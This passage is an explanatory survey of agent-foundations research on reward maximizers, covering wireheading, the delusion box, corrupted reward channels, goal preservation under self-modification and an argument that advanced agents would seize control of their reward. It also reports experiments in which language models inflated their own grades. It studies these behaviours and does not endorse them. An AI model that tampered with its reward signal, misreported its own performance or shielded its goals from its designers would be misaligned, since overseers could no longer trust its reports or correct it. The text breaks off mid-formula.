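# Informal impossibility claims in agent foundations: how they were formalized, confirmed or overturned

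## From an informal claim to a theorem

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what idealized agents can and cannot do. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and researchers usually idealize it by assuming it has far more computing power than any real machine. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) defines the field as "formal theories of agency and decision-making". Many of its best-known claims began as informal arguments that some kind of agent must fail: a machine that maximizes reward will seize the source of the reward, a machine that reasons by proof cannot trust its own successor, a machine with a fixed goal will resist shutdown. Researchers have since turned several of these arguments into definitions and theorems, which have not always supported the original claims.

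Work on agent foundations began before the field had that name. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, in 2000, and Hutter's students and colleagues, including Shane Legg and Jan Leike, developed its theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, came to similar questions out of concern about machines smarter than people. It published a research agenda in 2014 and later retitled it "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". A 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains that the new title was meant to distinguish it from another agenda MIRI was starting in parallel. Other researchers work largely in public on the forum LessWrong. One of them, Alex Altair, describes the job in *Agent foundations* (2025) as reading mathematics books,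 "pacing around thinking really hard" and trying to prove theorems. Commenters on the post dispute the value of working this way. Academic philosophers and computer scientists joined later, some to prove the claims and others to attack them.

In 2014 nobody had a design for a smarter-than-human system, so Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, looked for problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, argued that testing and program verification apply only to systems that already exist, whereas an argument from an agent's mathematical structure applies to every agent with that structure, built or not. They compared this with the 1930s, when Alan Turing worked out the limits of mechanical computers before anyone had made one. The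 drawback of a claim about all agents is that a single exception makes it false.

### The agent and its environment

Most of the formal work uses one simple model, which Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), sets out in full. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a score from a human supervisor. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of everything before step $t$. A *policy* $\pi$ maps each history to probabilities for the next action. An *environment* $\nu$ maps each history and the latest action to probabilities for the next observation and reward.

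In this model the agent is its policy. It has no body, memory chips or source code that the environment could damage, and it affects the world only through its actions. Leike calls the model dualistic and notes that it fits a chess program but not a real robot, which is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) informally surveys the obstacles that appear when the agent is no longer separate from its environment. The basic model cannot express a claim about an agent that rewrites itself, so proving such a claim requires extending the model first.

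Rewards over an endless future may add up to infinity, and discounting prevents that. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from step $t$ onward is

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy is its expected return given the history so far, that is, the probability-weighted average of $R_t$. The choice of $\gamma$ can reverse a decision. Suppose one plan gives a reward of 1 at each of the first ten steps and 0 afterward, while another gives 0 for the first ten steps and 1 at every step after that. At $\gamma = 0.9$ their values are about 0.65 and 0.35, so the agent chooses the first plan. At $\gamma = 0.99$ their values are about 0.10 and 0.90, so it chooses the second.

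A utility function gives each outcome or history a number, with higher numbers being better for the agent. Discounted reward is one example, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a broad class of utility functions. An expected utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

AIXI is a maximizer that starts out not knowing which environment it is in. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version in one line:

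$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program representing one way the world might be. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Each remaining program gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of the weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step $k$ to the last step $m$ of the agent's life. To their left, the sums average over what the agent might observe next, and each "max" picks the best action at that point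 in the future. The "arg max" at the front returns the action to take now. The agent learns without a separate learning rule, because programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum.

This version has a fixed lifetime and no discounting. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, give the discounted form that is now usual. They mix all the candidate environments into one, weighting each by its prior probability, and define AIXI as the policy with the highest value in that mixture.

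### Uncomputable problems

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program computes its actions. A problem here means an infinite family of questions, such as whether each possible program ever halts. The problem is computable if a single program can correctly answer any question in the family in finitely many steps, and uncomputable otherwise.

Turing's work of 1936 gave the classic example, the halting problem. Suppose a program $H$ could always determine whether a given program halts when run on its own text. We could then write a second program, $D$, that runs $H$ on its input and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts, looping forever if $H$ outputs "halts" and halting if $H$ outputs "loops". Given its own text, $D$ halts exactly when $H$ outputs "loops". So $H$ is wrong about $D$, and the same construction rules out any other candidate for $H$.

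The result rules out a single program that answers all the questions correctly. Any one question trivially has a program that answers it correctly, either "print yes" or "print no". The result also leaves room for a weaker kind of success. A program can run the program in question, answer "no" for as long as it keeps going, and switch to "yes" if it halts. These guesses always settle on the truth, although someone watching a long run of "no" never knows whether a switch is still to come. Problems that allow such converging guesses are *limit computable*. The same difficulty arises in the last sum of AIXI's definition, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce a given output. Hutter describes AIXI as "only limit-computable" and regards it as a definition more than an algorithm.

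### Four choices and a proof

In 1950, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. The exact concept has to be similar enough to the old one to be used in its place, but the two need not match everywhere, so a theorem about the exact concept may not settle the informal claim. In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser observes that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". Formalizations of claims about agents leave things out in four places: the class of agents, the class of environments, the definition of failure, and the order of "for all" and "there exists".

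One informal claim is that no agent can learn to do well in every environment. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved a version of it in 2011, which Kim and Lee restate. In this version, a policy succeeds if, in every environment of the class, its value eventually stays within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value attainable from its current position. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, succeeds for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. The result depends on the policy being deterministic. Kim and Lee construct an agent that acts at random a small fixed fraction of the time and prove that it succeeds for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$, provided that the hypotheses it considers include the truth about its own future returns.

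The order of the quantifiers matters just as much. Lattimore and Hutter proved that *for every* deterministic policy *there exists* an environment in which it falls short, so the environment can depend on the policy. With the quantifiers swapped, the statement would be that there exists a single environment in which every deterministic policy falls short. That is false, because the policy that is optimal in an environment does not fall short there.

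A short proof in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) shows how much can depend on the class of environments. The agent sees a reward signal that may differ from the true reward. If it may differ in any way, then for each environment the class also contains a mirror image, which looks identical to the agent but has the true rewards reversed. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least true reward that any policy can collect in the original environment, and $G$ the amount that the policy under study collects. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible, is $M-G$ in the original and $G-m$ in the mirror image. These add up to $M-m$, so one of them is at least half of $M-m$. Since this holds for every environment in the class, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues did not find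 this surprising, since allowing every corruption leaves no connection between the signal and the true reward. They took it as a reason to state how the two are connected.

A definition of failure can be too lenient or too harsh. Hutter showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. A definition can also be exact and measure the wrong thing. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled many informal definitions of intelligence into one formula, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Soares and Fallenstein praised the formula as the type of formalization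 they wanted, but objected that the top scorers would probably be agents that seize control of their own observations. Hutter's general response to mismatches between a definition and the informal idea is that rival formalizations can at least be compared, unlike rival intuitions.

Once the four choices are made, the claim can be proved or refuted by ordinary mathematics. A proof of a "for all" statement must work for an arbitrary member of the class, as the mirror-image argument does, while one counterexample is enough to refute the statement. A "there exists" statement can be proved with one example, but refuting it requires an argument that covers every member of the class.

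### "A reward maximizer must cheat"

According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. In 2012 Hutter asked whether AIXI would hack its reward system as people take drugs, and answered "Likely no, since long-term reward would be small (death)". Both were arguing informally about the same equation, but Hutter pictured an environment in which a robot ruins itself by hacking, while Yudkowsky pictured one in which the agent can hack without bad consequences for itself.

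If "cheat" means interfering with how the reward is produced, and we assume for now that the maximizers know their environment, the sentence can be read in at least five ways.

| Reading | Verdict | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Every maximizer cheats in every environment | False | One environment where no action reaches the reward mechanism, such as a plain game of chess |
| Every maximizer cheats wherever cheating is possible | False | One environment where cheating leads to early shutdown and a patient agent earns more by working |
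| There is an environment where every maximizer cheats | True | A button that gives full reward forever, with nothing else that pays as well |
| Some maximizer cheats in some environment | True | The same button and a single agent |
| Every maximizer cheats wherever cheating pays best | True | The meaning of "maximizer" |

The earlier discounting example provides the shutdown case. If cheating brings ten steps of full reward and then nothing, while honest work brings nothing for ten steps and full reward afterward, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ cheats and one with $\gamma = 0.99$ works. The true readings are weak. The button result holds for only one environment, and under the reading in the last line of the table, the whole dispute becomes about where cheating yields the most reward.

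Changing the class of agents changes the verdicts again. Suppose the maximizers have to learn about their environment, as AIXI does. Leike's thesis describes a "dogmatic" prior, a set of starting beliefs that locks such an agent into one policy as long as that policy yields some reward. An agent locked into leaving the button alone never learns what the button does, so not every maximizer cheats, even in the button environment. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) treats the matter formally and begins by specifying such details. Its agents follow AIXI closely, may alter their own inputs at will, and run on code that the environment can read and overwrite.

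### Confirmed, refuted, qualified, open

An informal claim is *confirmed* when someone has proved it for all the agents and environments it covered, using the claim's original sense of failure. It is *refuted* when a counterexample falls within that range and no substantial restricted version has survived. It is *qualified* when a proof exists but needs a condition that the original claim did not mention. Otherwise it is *open*, including when a published proof turns out to have a gap or when the only theorems concern something else with the same name.

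Soares and Fallenstein recount how one impossibility claim was refuted. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position and the opponent is free to reply as he likes. Poe assumed that a machine can only follow a single forced line. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized procedure that searches the tree of possible moves and replies, so it accounts for the opponent's freedom with more branches. This overturned Poe's claim completely, whereas the complaint about learning to do well everywhere still holds for deterministic agents, though Kim and Lee's randomized agent is an exception under their condition.

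Since one exception refutes a "must" claim, a strict reader could call nearly all such claims refuted, and a lenient one could rescue nearly all of them by adding conditions. Two rules limit this discretion. First, a claim's range comes from its original wording, chosen before anyone knew which cases would cause trouble. Second, adding a condition that merely repeats the conclusion does not make a claim "qualified". For example, the claim about reward maximizers cannot be qualified by adding "wherever cheating yields the most reward". Someone has to describe the agents and environments without mentioning how much reward cheating yields, and then prove that the cheating follows.

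## Must a reward maximizer tamper with its reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it rewards. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) writes on the LessWrong wiki that a reinforcement-learning agent that could replace its input with the one indicating maximum reward "would do so, regardless of the effect on the external environment". This is usually called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their own brains. Muehlhauser and Hibbard recount that the rats pressed it again and again, even instead of eating.

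The argument for the claim is that the agent maximizes only its reward signal, and the surest way to get a high signal is to take control of whatever produces it. This leaves out the downsides of tampering and whether the agent believes it can tamper. It also depends on the assumption that the agent maximizes the signal, and that assumption turned out to matter most.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a *delusion box*, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on the latest observation and passes the result to the agent. The starting program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, including one that sets the reward to 1 and keeps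 the rest of the observation the same.

They compared four agents, which differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What the box can supply | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its observations | A constant reward of 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, as judged from its observations | The shortest run of observations that counts as success | Yes |
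| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | A sequence that is easy to predict | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much it rules out about the environment | Only the output of its own program | Not consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, the argument is a comparison of two bounds. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because it yields 1 if the box exists and no less than 0 if it does not. Abstaining is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. The first quantity is larger once

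$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.6$, the agent starts using the box by the time $P$ reaches about 0.71. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become that confident. An agent with the dogmatic prior described in the previous section might never explore enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories that were improbable beforehand, since these eliminate the most hypotheses. If it feeds itself the output of its own program, it can at best learn that a box exists, and nothing more about the inner environment, so it has a reason not to alter its observations. This argument covers a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to converge to the same behavior. They present all these results as "statements" with "arguments", only some of which amount to proofs.

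Of the three agents that use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations and so blind themselves, whereas the reward-seeking agent falsifies only its reward and still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. Hutter's reply that an agent would avoid hacking its reward because hacking leads to death doesn't apply when the hack itself is harmless. A patient agent can then use the box and also guard against other dangers.

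### What tampering costs

The delusion box is free to use. Suppose instead that honest work pays 0.6 at every step, while tampering takes one step that pays 0, after which the signal reads 1 forever. It is simplest here to add up discounted rewards without the factor $1-\gamma$ from the previous section, which scales both options equally:

$$\text{honest} = \frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{tamper} = 0 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

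With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, working honestly is worth 6 and tampering is worth 9, so the agent tampers. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are 1.2 and 1, so it works honestly. The agent tampers exactly when $\gamma > 0.6$. If tampering took five steps without reward to set up, the condition would become $\gamma^5 > 0.6$, and the agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would stay honest, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

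The claim that a reward maximizer must tamper with its reward therefore holds under three conditions: the agent maximizes the signal it receives, is confident enough that it can control that signal, and is patient enough to accept the short-term loss. Ring and Orseau do more than restate that agents cheat when cheating benefits them. They describe a mechanism without mentioning its benefit to the agent, then derive that a reward-seeking agent would use it.

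### Maximizing something outside the signal

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) kept the agent a maximizer but changed what it maximizes. The agent infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model. Hibbard compares the agent to a dog owner who cares whether the dogs in the next room are content. The owner judges this from a mental picture of the dogs, and would gain nothing from a device that merely made them look happy.

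Hibbard's main example is small enough to check by hand. The environment has three yes-or-no variables that follow a fixed cycle, except for a 1% chance of a random flip at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it write its own observations. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will not do this, because after the next random flip it would lose track of the hidden variable and guess worse.

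One such agent refutes the broader claim that every expected utility maximizer will delude itself. It does not contradict Ring and Orseau, because their three deluded agents compute utility from observations alone. Hibbard acknowledges that the demonstration consists of examples and does not cover a whole class of agents, and that the designer must describe the target in advance well enough for the agent to find it in a model it has yet to learn. The result also depends on the random flips. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned the right model would no longer need to look, so this utility function would give it no reason to keep its observations accurate.

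*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) raises an objection. If utility depends on beliefs stored in the agent's memory, a cleaning robot might edit its memory until it believes the room is tidy. The paper leaves open whether proper belief updating removes this incentive. The answer depends largely on which beliefs the robot uses to evaluate the plan. If it uses its current, unedited model, it will predict that the room will be dirty and that it will falsely believe the room is tidy.

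*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, so that nobody has to write the function by hand. This change alone does not remove the agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. After seeing reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent keeps only the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. Its estimate of the state's value therefore equals $r$, however the reward was produced, and it ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer would.

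Their chess example shows how this goes wrong. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is worth +1. Both hypotheses value a neutral position at 0. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, the only hypothesis consistent with the sensor reading is that losing is worth +1. This plan scores 1, while a neutral position scores 0.

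The remedy is a restriction on actions. The agent makes two predictions about the reward in each state it might reach: what its sensor will show, and what an honest sensor would show given its present beliefs about the utility function. It may take an action only if the two agree. In the example, the rigged sensor is certain to show 1, while an honest one would show 1 with probability only 1/3, so the restriction forbids the plan. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent bound by this rule scores each action $a$ by

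$$\sum_{u}C(u)\sum_{s}u(s)\,B(s\mid a),$$

where $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the present probability of utility function $u$. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula. Losing is now worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1)+\frac{1}{3}(1)=-\frac{1}{3}$, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

In a toy model with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward, while the restricted agent chose only from the permitted actions. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions open. The permitted actions still include some self-deceptions, such as one that leaves the sensor stuck at 0 in the chess example, but the agent has no incentive to choose them.

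### When the evidence itself is corrupt

The restricted agent needs a prior over utility functions that matches its predictions wherever the sensor is accurate. One way to get such a prior is to start from a few states where the designer knows the sensor is accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* examines what happens without such knowledge. Its no-free-lunch theorem, which the previous section proved with mirror-image environments, allows any corruption. A second theorem shows that limiting the corruption may not be enough.

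Here at most $q$ states have a corrupt reward, the agent can move freely between states and remain in any of them, and high rewards are common. One agent maximizes the observed reward. Another uses the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes its expectation of the *true* reward. In some environments that meet these conditions, both still do almost as badly as possible. Their average regret per step is $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with 100 such states it is 0.99. Aiming at the true reward doesn't protect the second agent because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. It looks for the observed reward value it prefers and may find that value in a corrupt state.

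There are two ways out, and each needs an extra condition. One is *decoupled feedback*, which lets the agent learn a state's reward while it is somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower can learn the reward for showering only while it is in the shower. With decoupled feedback, it could ask someone in the kitchen. The agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if, for every state, it can observe that state's reward either from a location known to be safe or from more than $2q$ locations. With more than $2q$ locations, the agent can take a majority vote, since at most $q$ of the reports can be wrong. Everitt and his coauthors doubt that learning from a human's behavior usually meets this condition, because the agent sees only what the human does in the current state.

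The other way out is *quantilization*, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor had proposed. The agent visits every state and then chooses at random among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Corrupt states do the most harm when they are exactly the ones a maximizer would pick, and a random choice usually misses them. If a fraction $q/|S|$ of all states is corrupt, the average regret with the best threshold is at most

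$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

With one corrupt state in a thousand, the bound is about 0.06. It depends on high rewards being much more common than corrupt ones, and the agent gives up maximizing reward in exchange for safety.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019; revised 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. In the first, an agent interferes with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or with the feedback that trains that program. For example, some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. In the second, the agent leaves the program alone and falsifies the information the program receives, as when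 a cleaning robot covers its camera so that it sees no dirt.

For the first kind, they describe *current-reward-function optimization*, an idea that had circulated in several forms since at least 2007. The agent predicts the states each plan would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function. Changing the function later doesn't raise a plan's score, because the changed function isn't used to calculate it. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter add in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a clear principle of this kind saves designers from having to guess which agents are safe.

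In the numerical example, tampering was worth 9 because the altered function would give a reward of 1 at every later step. The present function rewards work, so it assigns 0 to a future in which the agent tampers and then stops working. If the agent tampers and then returns to work at once, it still loses a step, and the plan is worth $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, less than the 6 it would get by working without tampering. The result no longer depends on the agent's patience, since $0.6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is less than $0.6/(1-\gamma)$ for every discount factor below 1.

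This works only if the present function scores what will really happen. If the agent instead forges the data that the function scores, the function will return 1 at every later step, and tampering is again worth 9. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat forged inputs as a separate problem with its own design principles, and find that the two sets of principles together can prevent both kinds of tampering from becoming a means to reward. Their proofs use causal diagrams. Influencing some part of the world can be a means to reward only if a chain of causes runs from the agent's decision through that part to the reward, however capable the agent becomes. Such a chain shows only that an incentive is possible.

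An agent that judges everything by its current reward function may also have a reason to protect that function from changes by its designers, a problem the next section discusses.

### Would real agents want reward?

All the agents so far have a goal that someone wrote down. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from data while planning in an unfamiliar environment. In the main example, a box displays a number that shows how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can hypothesize that reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit all the past data. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.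 The reward will then match the number on the paper, which supports the second hypothesis.

The argument rests on six assumptions, in paraphrase:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias toward the goal we intended and against the goal of controlling the signal.
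4. A test that separates the two goals costs little by the standards of either.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an outcome out, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent discovers that its goal is to maximize the reward signal itself. Under the last two, it can take control of the signal and keep people from regaining it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

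The argument depends heavily on the third assumption. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the sending of the reward itself was what satisfied us. That is true, but an agent uses its prior to choose between hypotheses that fit equally well, so the argument needs the prior not to favor the intended goal too strongly. Whether the fifth assumption holds depends on how the system is deployed. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that it fails for systems restricted to a few simple actions, whereas internet access makes many complex ones possible. Cohen and colleagues also discuss several ways to avoid the outcome, including quantilization and short planning horizons, and explain their concerns about each. In the numerical example, a short horizon means a discount factor below 0.6. Since several of the assumptions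 are claims about what is likely, the argument is not a theorem, and by the standard used here its conclusion remains open.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned an earlier step in the argument. In common training methods, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust a network, strengthening whatever computations came before the reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot is dealing with trash when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it won't necessarily want to, because training has not strengthened button-pressing or thoughts of reward.

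The objection does not affect Ring and Orseau's results, because their reward-seeking agent maximizes reward by definition. It applies to the inference that a system trained with reward will plan to get reward. The weaker claim is that such training need not produce a reward-seeker, which a single trained system that does not seek reward would establish. Turner makes the stronger claim that training does not normally produce reward-seekers. Whether that is true depends on the training method and on what happens during training. For example, a robot that stumbled on the button early and got rewarded for it could well learn to press it.

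### Experiments with tampering

The early experiments put planners in environments where tampering clearly gave the most reward. Majha and colleagues ran an approximation of AIXI in grid worlds between 7 and 20 squares wide. One tile replaced the reward signal with the largest number the software would accept, about $10^{16}$. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while weaker planners sometimes missed it. This tests the least controversial form of the claim, that a maximizer tampers when tampering yields more reward than anything else and the maximizer can tell that it does.

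Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether training finds the exploit when nobody has programmed a planner to look for it. Their theoretical result assumes that a tampering action is available in every state, always gives the full reward of 1, and carries no penalty, while no honest action gives more than some amount $r$ below 1. Tampering is then better by at least $1-r$ at every discount factor, because the agent doesn't have to take an unrewarded step first.

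The experiment used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained for 500 rounds on judging the sentiment of film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and writing one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, an external score set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the last, the model's grade was the reward.

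On the summarization task, the Llama model that set its own reward reached a reward of about 0.95, while the measured quality of its work stayed near 0.05. With external scoring, both were about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On the sentiment task, self-grades exceeded measured quality by only about 0.20, even when they set the reward. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper and still do its task.

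The result supports the claim that a model will learn in training to use an exploit that is always available and has no drawback. It does not count against Turner, because the training directly rewarded giving high grades, which strengthened that habit. A model could acquire the habit without planning to obtain reward.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied a case in which tampering cannot yield enough reward to justify abandoning the task. The agent has three "needs", for exploring, picking things up and opening doors, and it receives a reward whenever they fall. The needs cannot fall by more than their starting level, so this reward totals at most 0.75 per episode, however the agent behaves. The agent can tamper by taking an extra action that resets all the needs to zero. It receives a separate reward for the task itself, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching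 a goal.

Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two tasks. At the settings used for the tampering runs, every layout had a solution that earned at least 1.46, about twice the most that a failing episode could earn. In the best solutions found, the agent pressed the reset once or twice and then completed the task. A reward maximizer in this environment may well tamper with its reward, but it still completes the task.

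Agents that Metoyer trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, mostly failed their tasks when a reset action was available. In the key-and-door task, 2 of 80 training runs succeeded with the reset available, against 71 of 80 without it. In the second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The failed agents' choices stayed close to random, and they pressed the reset on between 6% and 27% of steps, so they had not learned to press it constantly. Metoyer reads this as a failure to learn the task. The experiment therefore tests a version of the claim that the theorems do not cover, that an available shortcut can ruin an agent's performance even when the reward gives it no reason to abandon the task.

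A small penalty for each press changed the outcome. In the key-and-door task, 3 of 20 runs succeeded with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 succeeded with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering and neglect the task at 0.1.

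## Does an agent that can rewrite itself keep its goals?

An agent that can edit its own code can also edit its goals, and informal arguments about whether it will do so reach opposite conclusions. One argument is that it will swap a hard goal for an easy one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. Once it has done so, it has nothing left to achieve except stopping anyone from changing the setting back.

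Omohundro argues the opposite in *The basic AI drives* (2008), concluding that "almost all systems" will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent evaluates a change of goal using its current goal, and a future spent pursuing something else is bad by its current goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and so has good reason to refuse a modification that would make it burn them.

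Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function may refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function equals zero. An agent short of memory may delete parts of the function it doesn't expect to use. An agent may also give itself a desire for costly revenge and show this to its rivals so that they leave it alone, an exception Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman.

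### The Simpleton Gambit

By 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber had defined a self-modifying agent called the Gödel machine. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the machine may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied an agent that resembles AIXI but can rewrite its own code, in an environment that can read the code but not change it. They asked whether each of the reward-seeking, goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents from the previous section would modify itself to its own detriment.

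Their test case is an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that the agent can get more reward than it could any other way, but only by making itself unable to do anything except a default action. A utility maximizer accepts, and if it was wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little reward and no way to recover.

To value such a choice correctly, the agent must predict what its rewritten self would do. Ordinary planning assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every future step. In their companion paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau replace that action with the one the agent's code at that step would produce. The agent then values becoming a simpleton by what a simpleton would achieve.

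Accepting the gambit fits neither informal claim. The agent destroys its ability to pursue its goal, but it does so because accepting is the better choice under its present goal. The offer also depends on an environment that can inspect the agent's code and offer something in return for changing it. Shulman's exception similarly depends on rivals who inspect the utility function and respond to what they find.

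### Three ways to value a rewritten self

Everitt and colleagues exclude such deals by assuming that utility and observations depend only on the agent's actions in the world, not directly on its self-modifications. Each action $a_k$ combines something the agent does in the world with a choice about its future self. In *policy modification*, the agent chooses the policy $\pi_{k+1}$ that will select its next action. In *utility modification*, it chooses a new utility function $u_{k+1}$, and its future self does whatever is best according to that function.

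The agent can make any modification at any step and knows which of its actions modify it. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a learning algorithm follows one fixed rule from histories to actions even as its behavior changes with new data.

Suppose that at step $t$ the agent considers an action $a_k$ that it might take at step $k$, after history $h$. Let $h'$ be the history once it has acted and seen the result. $Q$ is the value of the action, $V$ the value of continuing from $h'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over possible observations. The agent can calculate $Q$ in three ways:

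$$\begin{aligned}
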